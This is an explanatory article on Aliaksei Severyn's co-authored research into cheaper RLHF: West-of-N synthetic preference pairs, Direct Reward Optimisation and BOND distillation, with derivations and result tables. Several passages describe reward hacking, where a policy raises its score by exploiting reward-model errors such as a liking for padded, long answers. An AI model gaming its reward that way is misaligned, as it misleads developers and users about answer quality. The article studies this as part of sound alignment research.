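# Aliaksei Severyn's research on reducing the cost of human preference data

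## Why human preference labels are costly, and what Severyn worked on

Aliaksei Severyn is a computer scientist at Google who works on language models and their post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In 2024 he co-authored three papers on cheaper ways to align these models, meaning to train them to give the answers people prefer. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) makes training comparisons from a model's own best and worst answers. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) proposes Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), which learns from single ratings such as a thumbs-up. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to give in one try the kind of answer that otherwise requires generating several and selecting one. All three papers start from the standard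 procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and each aims to reduce a different expense in it.

### How preference labels train a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word over a large body of text and then learns to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model is fluent and follows instructions, but it has had little training on which of two passable answers a person would prefer. Nobody can write that preference down as a formula, but people do recognise a better answer when they see one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, Lambert describes a core intuition behind the method: telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

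RLHF therefore begins with comparisons. The model produces two answers to a prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. The prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer form a preference pair.

A second model, the reward model, then learns to turn these choices into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical treatment of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a single number r(x, y), and it assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on their two numbers:

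P(y₊ beats y₋ | x) = exp(r(x, y₊)) / (exp(r(x, y₊)) + exp(r(x, y₋)))

The right-hand side equals σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by maximising the average of log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)) over the preference pairs. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. A single scale also cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), which a group of raters may well have.

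In the third step the language model itself changes. The literature calls it the policy, π, because it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E(r(x, y)) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E averages over prompts and over answers drawn from π, and π₀ is the reference policy, normally the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π moves its weight to answers that are improbable under π₀. The regularisation strength τ sets the price of that movement.

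This problem has an exact solution:

π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x), the average of exp(r(x, y)/τ) over answers from the reference policy, makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r = τ log(π⋆/π₀) + τ log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives τ log Z(x) − τ · KL(π ‖ π⋆) for each prompt. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π⋆, so π⋆ is the solution.

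The best policy is the reference policy with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its score divided by τ. Suppose the reference policy produces two answers equally often and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. With τ = 1 the better-scored answer rises to 73% of the output, and with τ = 0.2 it rises to 99.3%. If the reference policy never gives an answer, the best policy never gives it either, whatever its score. Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it directly for a real model. Researchers usually approach π⋆ by reinforcement learning, repeatedly sampling answers from the current policy, scoring them, and making the high-scoring ones more likely. This sampling adds to the computation needed for training, which Richemond and colleagues list as a drawback.

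The reweighting has the same effect whether a score is deserved or mistaken. If raters tended to favour long answers, the reward model has probably learned to favour length, and the policy can then raise its score by padding its answers. Earning a higher score through the reward model's errors, without giving a better answer, is called reward hacking. The KL penalty limits this by keeping the policy near text on which the reward model is more likely to be right, but it cannot correct the scores. It also helps the policy keep what it learned in pre-training.

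Best-of-N sampling also uses a reward model, but without training the policy. The policy generates N answers to the prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. Sessa and colleagues describe the method as surprisingly simple and strong. It too is open to reward hacking, since a larger N gives more chances of generating an answer that the reward model overrates.

### What the labels cost

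Everything after the first step depends on the preference pairs, and good ones are expensive. Lambert estimates the spending at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. His example of a smaller contract is about $500,000 for weekly batches delivered over six weeks. Teams can expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones, and Lambert thinks millions of dollars are probably spent on data that never reaches a final model. These are a practitioner's estimates in an industry where few prices are published, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.

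The labour behind such sums is easier to document. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the largest recent open sets of human comparisons, built at the chip company NVIDIA. The set has 40,476 samples. Three to five people independently judged each sample and wrote a sentence or two of justification, so the samples that were kept took at least 121,000 judgements. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Over half of the samples went to specialists, who needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code questions, and fluency in the language for multilingual ones.

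Even then, people disagreed. Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar judgements for each sample and dropped the sample if those three still lay far apart. Agreement in the finished set is high (a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect), partly because the team discarded these disagreements. Careful labelling also doesn't produce a faultless reward model. The best ones that the team trained on this data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, and 73.7% on JudgeBench, a test of models as judges, both records at the time.

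The expense recurs for two further reasons. First, labels work best on on-policy data, meaning answers from the model being trained or, in the looser sense Lambert uses for preference data, from closely related models. Comparisons between an older model's answers show less about the current model's mistakes, so developers collect new ones. Lambert counts 14 stages of collection for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Second, judging gets harder as models improve. Richemond and colleagues point out that raters more often face two strong answers of similar quality, and they warn that collecting comparisons might become self-defeating over time.

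Developers have meanwhile found other sources of reward. In early 2024, Google's method was still close to the standard one. *Gemma* (2024), the technical report on Google's open models, describes collecting preference pairs from human raters, training a Bradley-Terry reward function on them "similarly to Gemini", and using reinforcement learning against it. Google was already using a large model as an automatic rater to tune the training and guard against reward hacking. By *Gemini 2.5* (2025), it was combining reward modelling with rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether an answer is correct, and rewards from generative models acting as judges.

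Human labels are still used for tasks where no program can check the answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of writing an engaging story, since no rule can mark its pace and plot right or wrong. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data in 2025. Lambert wrote in 2026 that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that many new teams skip human collection and rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models. Cheaper human labels should therefore be most valuable for open-ended writing and conversation, and of little value for mathematics with checkable answers.

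### Which cost each paper set out to cut

Pace and colleagues argue that a reward model's quality depends on how many comparisons it learns from, which answers those comparisons cover, and how accurate the labels are. Human data falls short on all three at any given budget because it is slow and expensive to collect, noisy, and often about answers from some other model. Cheaper substitutes existed before West-of-N, notably using a large language model in place of the human rater. Pace and colleagues wanted synthetic pairs that were on-policy and less noisy than a language model's labels, so they aimed to improve the reward model as much as to cut costs. They suggest spending the money saved on closer checks of the initial preference data, because any fault in it carries over.

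DRO addresses the cost of collecting comparisons between responses. These comparisons generally come from paid raters, whereas ordinary users give far more thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on single answers in the course of their day. Richemond and colleagues observe that most user logs contain one answer and perhaps one reaction to it. A method that needs pairs cannot use these logs directly. Google was already collecting both comparisons and feedback on single responses from its raters when it built the first Gemini models (*Gemini*, 2023).

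BOND is only loosely related to making human data cheaper. Sessa and colleagues start with a finished reward model and try to get more out of it, so their method doesn't reduce the number of labels that someone had to pay for. They aim to cut the cost of Best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers for every one the user sees and so costs roughly N times as much to run. A service with many users incurs that cost continually, while the developer pays for training only once per model.

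### Severyn's part in the work

Severyn received his doctorate from the University of Trento in 2015. According to *Aliaksei Severyn*, an undated profile in the business directory The Org, he has worked at Google since June of that year, is now a research director, and led the post-training of the free-tier Gemini model. Only the profile supports that last claim. *Gemini*, a primary source, lists him as co-lead for "Gemini App Core Modeling, Conversationality" and defines a lead as someone responsible for a sub-team throughout the project. *Gemini 2.5* also lists him as a contributor but gives no roles.

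Severyn was interested in doing without human labels before RLHF was used for chatbots. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Aliaksei Severyn*, lists three papers from 2017 with Mostafa Dehghani as first author, all on weak supervision, which means training on machine-produced labels that may be wrong. In the first, *Neural Ranking Models with Weak Supervision*, Dehghani, Severyn and their co-authors trained a neural network to rank search results. As labels, they used the output of BM25, a standard ranking formula that needs no training, across 5 million queries from a public log. According to the abstract on Google Research's page *Aliaksei Severyn*, the network outperformed BM25 by over 13% on a collection of news articles and over 35% on a large web collection in mean average precision, a measure of how near the top the relevant documents appear. The other two papers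 dealt with the errors in such labels.

A student model can thus do better than its teacher, and West-of-N relies on the same possibility. But errors in machine-made labels can do more harm in RLHF than they did in search. A search ranker only orders existing documents, whereas a policy writes new text and, during training, drifts towards whatever its scorer overrates.

Between the two periods, Severyn worked mostly on models that edit text, often with the people who later joined him on West-of-N. He co-wrote a 2021 paper on correcting grammar in many languages with Jonathan Mallinson, Eric Malmi and Sebastian Krause. The team pre-trained a model on artificial errors, then used it to clean up the labels of a noisy public dataset. Mallinson, Malmi and Krause were also core contributors to the first Gemini models.

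West-of-N came out of this group. Its first author, Alizée Pace, was a doctoral researcher in Zürich and Tübingen who did the work during an internship at Google. Severyn is listed last, a position that in this field often goes to the senior researcher. The other two papers are mainly other people's work. DRO lists him 11th of 18 authors, next to Mallinson, and marks Pierre Richemond, Yunhao Tang, Rémi Munos and Bilal Piot as equal contributors. BOND lists him 17th of 20, in a team with close ties to Gemma. Dadashi reports on *Robert Dadashi's Homepage* that he has led post-training of the Gemma models since late 2023, and Hussenot, the third author, also leads Gemma post-training. BOND appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, while dblp listed the other two papers only as preprints in February 2026.

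Severyn is the only author common to all three papers, which is the main reason to read them together. The idea that they form a single research program is an interpretation of his publication record. He appears to have made no public statement of his own about alignment, so his views on it are known only through papers he co-wrote.

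## West-of-N: making preference pairs from a model's best and worst answers

West-of-N changes one part of RLHF, the reward model's training data. For each prompt, the policy generates N answers. An existing preference model selects the best and worst, which become a new preference pair without human judgment. The name combines "Best-of-N" and "Worst-of-N". Pace and colleagues presented the method at a workshop of the ICLR machine learning conference in 2024, and a later version of the paper added a third dataset.

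West-of-N is a kind of self-training, an idea from the 1960s. A teacher model learns from labelled examples and labels a larger unlabelled set, and a student model then learns from both. In the simplest version for preferences, the policy writes two answers and the teacher picks the better one. This works badly, because two answers from the same model are often close in quality and the teacher mislabels many such pairs. Earlier self-training work kept only high-confidence labels to reduce these errors. West-of-N goes further and searches a pool of answers for the pair the teacher can label with the most confidence.

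### From 64 answers to one preference pair

The first step is to train the teacher, or base preference model, on the existing labels. In the main experiments, it takes a prompt with two answers side by side and outputs "A" or "B". It doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption because it doesn't have to place answers on a single scale. Such pairwise models can be more accurate than models that score one answer at a time. The student has to score answers individually, because reinforcement learning needs a number for each.

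The policy then writes 64 answers to each unlabelled prompt. Comparing every answer with every other would take 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 comparisons, so Pace and colleagues run an elimination tournament. They first compare the answers in 32 random pairs. Knockout rounds among the 32 winners then find the best answer in 31 comparisons. The same process among the 32 losers, with the worse answer advancing each time, finds the worst in another 31. The total is 94 comparisons, under 5% of the full number. However, one wrong judgment in an early round can eliminate the best answer.

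An optional filter then removes doubtful pairs. One version keeps only pairs for which the base model gives the preferred answer a high probability of winning. Another keeps pairs in which both answers are reasonably likely under the policy, so that the reward model trains on the kind of text it will later score. The researchers chose the cut-off by testing several on validation data. They then trained a new reward model on human and synthetic pairs in equal proportion.

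Labelling the pairs requires computation rather than human time. For 32,000 prompts, about half the number in the summarisation set used in the experiments, the procedure generates roughly two million answers and makes three million comparisons.

### What the experiments found

Pace and colleagues tested West-of-N on three datasets. Reddit TL;DR has 64,000 human-judged pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless set has 170,000 human-judged pairs of chatbot replies. UltraFeedback has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, rated by GPT-4. The policy and reward models were T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) for the first two datasets and Gemma 2B for the third. In the main tests, the researchers trained the base model on half of the human labels and used only the prompts from the other half for West-of-N, so they could compare the synthetic pairs with the human labels those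 pairs replaced.

They also compared West-of-N with two other sources of synthetic pairs. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a large language model replaces the human rater in choosing between two answers. In reinforcement learning from contrast distillation (RLCD), a model writes two answers under contrasting prompts, for example one asking for an accurate summary and one asking for an inaccurate summary. The answer to the first prompt is then labeled as the better one. Both alternatives also used the human half of the data for training.

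The table gives the results, in percentages, that Pace and colleagues reported in the first version of the paper. Accuracy is the share of held-out human choices that the reward model predicts correctly. The win rate is how often a separate judge model rates the reward model's pick from 64 answers above a single ordinary answer from the fine-tuned policy.

| Reward model's training data | TL;DR accuracy | TL;DR win rate | Helpful accuracy | Helpful win rate | Harmless accuracy | Harmless win rate |
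|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human labels | 70.9 | 85.2 | 65.5 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 70.1 |
| Half, plus RLAIF | 71.1 | 88.3 | 66.1 | 68.7 | 69.9 | 60.8 |
| Half, plus RLCD | 68.8 | 86.8 | 65.6 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 69.1 |
| All the human labels | 71.6 | 89.7 | 66.1 | 74.2 | 72.3 | 72.5 |
| Half, plus West-of-N | 72.5 | 90.4 | 66.7 | 73.8 | 72.3 | 73.3 |

West-of-N did about as well as the missing half of the human labels. Its win rate was 90.4%, compared with 89.7% for the human labels, and the difference is smaller than the standard error of about one percentage point for a win rate near 90% measured on 1,000 prompts. Its advantage over RLAIF and RLCD is clearer, especially on harmlessness, where adding RLAIF's labels cut the win rate by nine points. Pace and colleagues suggest that the labelling model could not always recognise harmful content as well as people do.

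The human-labeled pairs and the West-of-N pairs also differ in both who judged the answers and which models wrote them. The human-labeled pairs contain answers from other models, while the West-of-N pairs are on-policy, and Pace and colleagues think this second difference explains much of the result. The experiment therefore doesn't show that machine labels are as good as human labels on the same answers. Human labels on fresh on-policy pairs might well have worked better than either set.

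An ablation on TL;DR, which tested the method with parts removed, shows how much it matters to pair the best answer with the worst. Plain self-training on two random answers lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 70.2% and barely changed the win rate, which went from 85.2% to 85.0%. West-of-N raised accuracy to 72.5% and the win rate to 90.4%. Pairing the best answer with a random one gave a win rate of 87.0% but the lowest accuracy, 69.5%. The authors attribute the differences to wrong labels. Wrong labels can't fully explain them, because a label saying that the best of 64 answers beats a random one should be right more often than a label on two random answers.

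Some of the accuracy gain may also come from the teacher's pairwise format, which lets it compare two answers instead of scoring one alone. The teacher and the student both scored 72.5% on TL;DR, so the student may mainly have recovered the accuracy that a single-answer model loses when it trains on the same human data.

West-of-N can also run in rounds. After reinforcement learning, the improved policy writes new answers, the latest reward model picks the best and worst, and a new reward model is trained on those pairs. A second round on TL;DR lowered the reward model's accuracy from 72.5% to 71.5% but raised the policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 75.0% to 80.8%. Pace and colleagues argue that accuracy on old human comparisons is a poor guide to how well a reward model performs on the policy's current answers. The win rate under the other judge rose much less, from 90.4% to 91.2%,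 so the second round may partly have moved the reward model towards GPT-4's preferences.

No person judged the outputs in any of these tests. The main judge was a smaller T5 model that Pace and colleagues trained on held-out human choices, and it agreed with people on about 71% of TL;DR pairs. It learned from the same kind of raters as the reward models, so it could share their biases, such as a liking for length. Compared with using half the human labels, West-of-N raised the best-of-64 win rate most on TL;DR according to this judge (5.2 points, against 0.4 on Helpful and 3.2 on Harmless), but most on Harmless according to GPT-4 (9.5 points, against 2.2 on TL;DR and 3.4 on Helpful). After reinforcement learning on TL;DR, the win rate according to GPT-4 was 69.2% with half the human labels, 70.6% with all of them and 70.9% with West-of-N.

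### The accuracy theorem

Pace and colleagues support the method with a short theorem. Let P\* be the true probability that people prefer one answer to another, and P the base model's estimate of it. If P is never off by more than ε, for any pair of answers, then as N grows without limit the chosen pair satisfies

P\*(best beats worst) ≥ 1 − 2ε

The proof compares the chosen pair with an ideal pair, one in which people always prefer the first answer. The base model gives the ideal pair a probability of at least 1 − ε. The chosen pair has the highest estimate of any pair, so its estimate is also at least 1 − ε. The true probability can be lower than the estimate by at most ε, so it is at least 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.1, people agree with the label at least 80% of the time. With ε = 0.25, the guarantee falls to 50%, the level of chance.

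Both premises are hard to satisfy. The error limit must hold for every pair of answers the policy could produce, however unusual. Test accuracy can't guarantee this because it is an average. A model that is nearly right on almost all pairs but completely wrong on a few would have an ε close to 1.

The other premise is that an ideal pair exists. It may not for some prompts, such as a simple question to which the policy gives only reasonable answers. If people prefer the best available answer to the worst only 90% of the time, the same argument gives a bound of 0.9 − 2ε, or 70% at ε = 0.1. This bound also applies to a finite pool of 64 answers, provided the search finds the pair with the highest estimate. The first version of the paper stated the 1 − 2ε bound without requiring N to grow, and the later version added that requirement.

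### When the extremes are mistakes

An answer can rank first among 64 because it is good or because the base model scores it too highly, and choosing the highest- and lowest-scored answers selects for both. Whether this is harmful depends on the kind of errors the model makes.

Suppose each score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, both following a normal curve with the same spread. The model then ranks two random answers correctly 75% of the time, which is close to the accuracies in the table. With errors like these, pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 answers works well. On average, half of the top answer's lead over the mean is error, but the gap in true quality between the two answers is still wide enough that the label is right more than 99% of the time.

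Suppose that one answer in a hundred has some feature that the model hugely overrates. Two random answers include one of these only 2% of the time, but a pool of 64 includes at least one 47% of the time, and the model then picks it as the best. The confidence filter keeps it because the model is highly confident in its wrong judgment. Reward hacking therefore starts earlier than usual, when the training data is made, and the student learns the mistake as a rule that reinforcement learning can exploit.

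Pace and colleagues expected that label quality might eventually fall as N grew, but they found no decline up to N = 64. They also checked the labels against GPT-4's judgments, and agreement rose with N. This is reassuring for short summaries, though longer answers have more room for features that a model overrates. In the first version of the paper, Pace and colleagues suggested that future work could train several base models and discard pairs on which the models disagree.

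Later research did find that results got worse at larger N, in a related setting. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs made from the best and worst of 5 answers gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, though that figure comes from another team's run. With 400 answers, the win rate fell to 42.0%. Pairing the best of 400 with the worst of a random five raised it to 49.1%.

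The rejected answer therefore caused the trouble. Xiao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of scores and found that pairs worked best when the rejected answer scored about two standard deviations below the mean. If scores follow a normal curve, the lowest of 64 is on average 2.3 standard deviations below the mean and the lowest of 400 about 3.0, so West-of-N may have stopped near a good value. This evidence is indirect, because the same pairs can affect a policy and a reward model differently.

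### How far the method carries over

Gains from West-of-N shrink when its base model is weak. On TL;DR, it added 1.6 points of accuracy to a base model trained on human labels, 1.3 points to one trained only on RLAIF labels, and 0.8 points to one trained only on RLCD labels. The RLAIF version, which uses no human preference labels, reached 69.9% accuracy, one point below the model trained on half the human labels. With GPT-4 as the judge, its win rate was nearly the same as that of West-of-N with a human-label base (74.8% against 75.0%), but the gap was larger with a judge trained on human choices (86.2% against 90.4%). West-of-N thus reduces the need for human labels, but removes it only when another model's labels replace them.

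*Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) reported less favourable results for West-of-N, comparing it with RLAIF and RLCD using four reward models on three datasets. RLCD beat West-of-N in all 24 tests, half of them with synthetic data alone and half with human data added. On TL;DR, adding West-of-N pairs to the human labels changed accuracy by less than half a point in either direction. But a single large model, PaLM 2-L, generated the synthetic data, so West-of-N probably lost the benefit of on-policy answers. The tests also measured accuracy on existing comparisons, which fell in the second round of West-of-N while win rates rose.

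The quality of the labeller also mattered in *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025), which started from only 1,000 human pairs. Labelling new pairs with the reward model's own scores brought small gains at best, while labels from a strong outside reward model brought larger ones. The paper's own method makes slightly altered copies of the numerical representations of answers that people have already judged, instead of generating new answers. It did better than both approaches and cut generation time from 3.6 hours to 0.2.

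The right size for the pool is a further question. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, derived the scores that a reward model would learn from unlimited data of this kind. In a simplified case, where the best and the worst answer come from separate pools, the ideal score of an answer is

r(y) = log(chance that y is the best of N / chance that y is the worst of N) + constant

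When no single answer is very probable, this score is close to (N − 1) · log(F/(1 − F)), where F is the share of the policy's answers that are worse than y. The score rises with F, so it preserves the true ranking, but its scale depends on N. At N = 64, an answer better than 75% of the others would score about 138 points higher than one better than 25%, although a lead of two points already implies an 88% preference. Real training produces much smaller gaps, and the human pairs in the training data should reduce them further. Training still tends to exaggerate differences, and multiplying all scores by some factor weakens the KL penalty just as dividing τ by that factor would.

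A larger N also narrows the range of comparisons. Nearly all pairs then match an excellent answer with a terrible one, so the reward model gets little training on answers of middling quality. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but the 8,192 pairs required half as many generated answers.

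Pukdee and colleagues assume a judge who always identifies the best and worst answers correctly, so this advice doesn't necessarily apply to West-of-N, whose labels are plentiful but whose results were worst at N = 2. West-of-N's judge makes mistakes, and the method needs a large pool of answers to get its labels right, so it has to accept the narrower range of comparisons.

### Asking people about the uncertain pairs

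Another way to reduce the number of labels needed is to keep the human raters but choose more carefully which answers they compare. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, developed at Google DeepMind. The policy, a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, writes 16 answers to a prompt. A reward model with 100 small add-on networks then predicts the rater's choice for every pair. The rater sees the pair on which the 100 predictions differ most, since the model should learn most from that choice. West-of-N instead selects a pair on which the model's prediction has little uncertainty, and uses that prediction as the label.

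The system matched standard RLHF trained on 200,000 choices while using fewer than 20,000. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction in the choices needed at one million choices, but they get that figure by extending a fitted curve far beyond the data. Part of the measured gain comes from updating the policy continually as choices arrive, whereas the standard method collected all its comparisons from the starting model.

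The "human" choices came from a simulator, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real feedback. Its choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which suits a learner that assumes the same formula. Real raters follow it less closely, so the saving in data could be smaller with people. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report a more modest saving, with equal or better results from as little as a sixth of the annotated data. Their two new selection methods favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, which is closer to West-of-N's use of the best and worst answers.

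The two approaches can be combined, with people judging the uncertain pairs and a model labelling the obvious ones. Asghari and colleagues' system does something similar. It sends the rater the most uncertain pair, but also uses the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers to update the policy.

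## BOND: training a model to give its best-of-N answer in one try

In BOND (Best-of-N Distillation), Sessa and colleagues use a finished reward model to train the policy to give, in a single try, the kind of answer that Best-of-N sampling would select. This saves computation once the model is in use, but it doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed to train the reward model, and the method relies on that model's scores without correcting them.

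BOND training can save more computation than it uses after fairly few requests. Suppose a run takes 10,000 steps, each with 128 prompts and three generated answers per prompt, for a total of 3.8 million answers. A service using Best-of-16 generates 15 extra answers per request, so it would generate that many extra answers after about 256,000 requests. This leaves out the computation needed to update the model's weights, but a popular service would quickly save that much too.

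### The Best-of-N distribution

To imitate Best-of-N sampling, the policy needs to match how often it returns each answer. Let F(y) be the reward quantile of an answer y, meaning the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score no higher than y. If ties never occur, y wins when one of the N draws is y and the other N − 1 all score lower. Any of the N draws could be the one that produces y, so

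π_BoN(y) = π₀(y) · N · F(y)^(N−1)

With N = 4, an answer of median quality becomes half as likely as before, since 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5. An answer at the 90th percentile becomes about 2.9 times as likely, and one at the 10th percentile becomes 0.004 times as likely. Only answers above roughly the 63rd percentile become more likely. For any N, no answer can become more than N times as likely.

Real models sometimes write the same answer twice. Sessa and colleagues' exact formula allows for this by replacing the factor N with a correction between 1 and N, but they found that the correction made little difference in practice.

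The formula also solves the KL-regularised objective of standard RLHF when the reward is r = log F(y) and τ = 1/(N − 1). The general solution is π₀(y) exp(r/τ)/Z, and with these choices exp(r/τ) equals F(y)^(N−1). Z is the average of F^(N−1) over the reference policy's answers. F takes all values between 0 and 1 equally often over those answers, so Z = 1/N, and dividing by Z gives the factor N in the formula.

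Choosing N therefore sets the regularisation strength τ. Best-of-4 corresponds to τ = 1/3 and Best-of-16 to τ = 1/15. The KL divergence from the reference policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64.

A logarithmic reward mainly discourages bad answers. Moving an answer from the 10th to the 20th percentile adds 0.69 to the reward, as much as moving it from the 50th to the 100th.

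### Matching the distribution

BOND trains the policy to bring its distribution close to π_BoN. KL divergence can measure the distance in two ways, depending on which distribution's answers it averages over. The forward KL divergence, KL(π_BoN ‖ π), averages over the winners of Best-of-N sampling and penalises the policy for assigning too little probability to answers that often win. The backward KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_BoN), averages over the policy's own answers and penalises it for giving answers that rarely win.

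Suppose the target splits its output evenly between answers A and B. A policy that gives only A has a backward divergence of log 2, or 0.69, but an infinite forward divergence because it never gives B. Another policy gives A a quarter of the time, B a quarter of the time, and a bad answer C half the time. Its forward divergence is 0.69 and its backward divergence is infinite.

Reducing the forward divergence amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the winning answers, a method the developers of Llama 2 had already proposed, and can leave the policy too spread out. Reducing the backward divergence amounts to reinforcement learning with the log quantile as the reward, and can make the policy collapse onto a narrow range of answers. BOND minimises a weighted average of the two, called the Jeffreys divergence. The main experiments weight them equally.

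Sessa and colleagues first tested this on XSum, a summarisation dataset, using T5 models. The reward model checked whether the source text supported the summary, so the test didn't involve human preferences. They estimated an answer's quantile by comparing its score with those of 16 answers from the reference policy. With N set to 4, 8 or 16, the equal mix reduced both divergences. It also raised the average log quantile about as much as the backward divergence alone did, while the forward divergence alone raised it less. A language model trained to predict the quantile directly worked about as well as the 16 samples.

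### Repeating a Best-of-2 step

A large N makes this training difficult. Finding the best answers requires many samples, and any error in the estimated quantile F grows because the formula raises F to the power N − 1. Estimating a quantile of 0.90 as 0.95 multiplies the answer's target probability by about 1.18 when N = 4 and by about 30 when N = 64.

Sessa and colleagues avoid this with Iterative BOND, which trains the policy towards the Best-of-2 distribution of an anchor. The anchor begins as the reference policy, and after each round the newly trained policy replaces it. Taking the best of two answers that have each already won a Best-of-2 is the same as taking the best of four, so four exact rounds equal Best-of-16 and ten equal Best-of-1,024.

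On XSum, the reward levelled off when N was fixed at 4, 8 or 16, but kept rising with repeated Best-of-2 or Best-of-4 steps. The two approaches reached essentially the same log quantile at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. Repeating small steps therefore saves samples and removes the need to choose N in advance, but it doesn't improve quality at a given divergence.

The paper relates this loop to iterated amplification, a 2018 proposal by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei for training models on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. In that proposal, the improving model helps the human overseer, so supervision improves as the model does. BOND's reward model stays the same throughout, so later rounds only optimize further for the same reward.

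J-BOND, the version for larger models, needs just three answers per prompt. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes one answer, the anchor writes two, and the reward model scores all three.
2. For the forward part, training makes the better of the two anchor answers more likely.
3. For the backward part, the policy's answer receives a reward of −log 16, about −2.77, if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise. A KL penalty with τ = 1, the value that corresponds to N = 2, holds the policy near the anchor.
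4. The anchor's weights move a small fraction of the way towards the policy's, 2% in the main experiment.

The number 16 comes from matching the ideal reward at the median. A median answer loses to both anchor answers a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is 0.25 × −log 16 = log 0.5, which is the log of its quantile. The expected reward is also close to the ideal at the 10th percentile (−2.25 against −2.30), but at the 1st percentile the penalty is much too mild (−2.72 against −4.61). Near the top, the reward hardly separates good answers from excellent ones, so most of that signal has to come from the forward part.

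In standard RLHF, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy throughout training. J-BOND instead keeps the policy close to an anchor that follows it, so the policy can move any distance from its starting point if training goes on long enough. An optional extra penalty slows this movement, but it also uses the moving anchor.

In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2025) call iterative BOND "prohibitively expensive in practice" and propose a more efficient method based on its connection to self-play, in which a model trains against itself. Their criticism probably applies more to the version with many samples per prompt than to J-BOND.

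### Comparison with standard RLHF

The larger experiments trained Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on conversational prompts. Sessa and colleagues used the 2B model to test J-BOND's settings. Moving the anchor faster made the reward rise sooner, and the extra KL penalty gave a higher reward at the same distance from the reference policy. On the 7B model, moving the anchor a little at every step produced the same reward as replacing it every 50 steps, with a much smaller KL divergence.

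They then compared J-BOND with REINFORCE on the 7B model. REINFORCE is a simple reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an answer more likely when it scores above a baseline, here the score of a second answer to the same prompt. They ran REINFORCE at four regularisation strengths (τ = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1), and its results depended heavily on τ. J-BOND reached a higher reward than any of the four runs at the same KL divergence. However, J-BOND used three answers per prompt while REINFORCE used two, and the rewards were measured with the same reward model used to train both.

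The conference version of the paper, published in 2025, adds tests that don't rely on that reward model. In one, Google's Gemini rated each policy's answers against those of three models from the company Mistral, on a scale from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better). The other tests are four benchmarks, scored in percentages: GPQA (science), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), and Big Bench Hard (mixed reasoning).

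| Test | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPQA | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| GSM8K | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Big Bench Hard | 53.3 | 54.1 |

J-BOND's lead is consistent, as Sessa and colleagues say, but they also call it significant, and Gemini's scores differ by only 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale three points wide, in a table with no error margins. The nearly nine-point gain on GSM8K is much stronger evidence, since its questions have definite answers. No people judged the outputs. The reported numbers come from the best of several checkpoints for each method, so we can't tell from them whether quality later fell while the reward kept rising.

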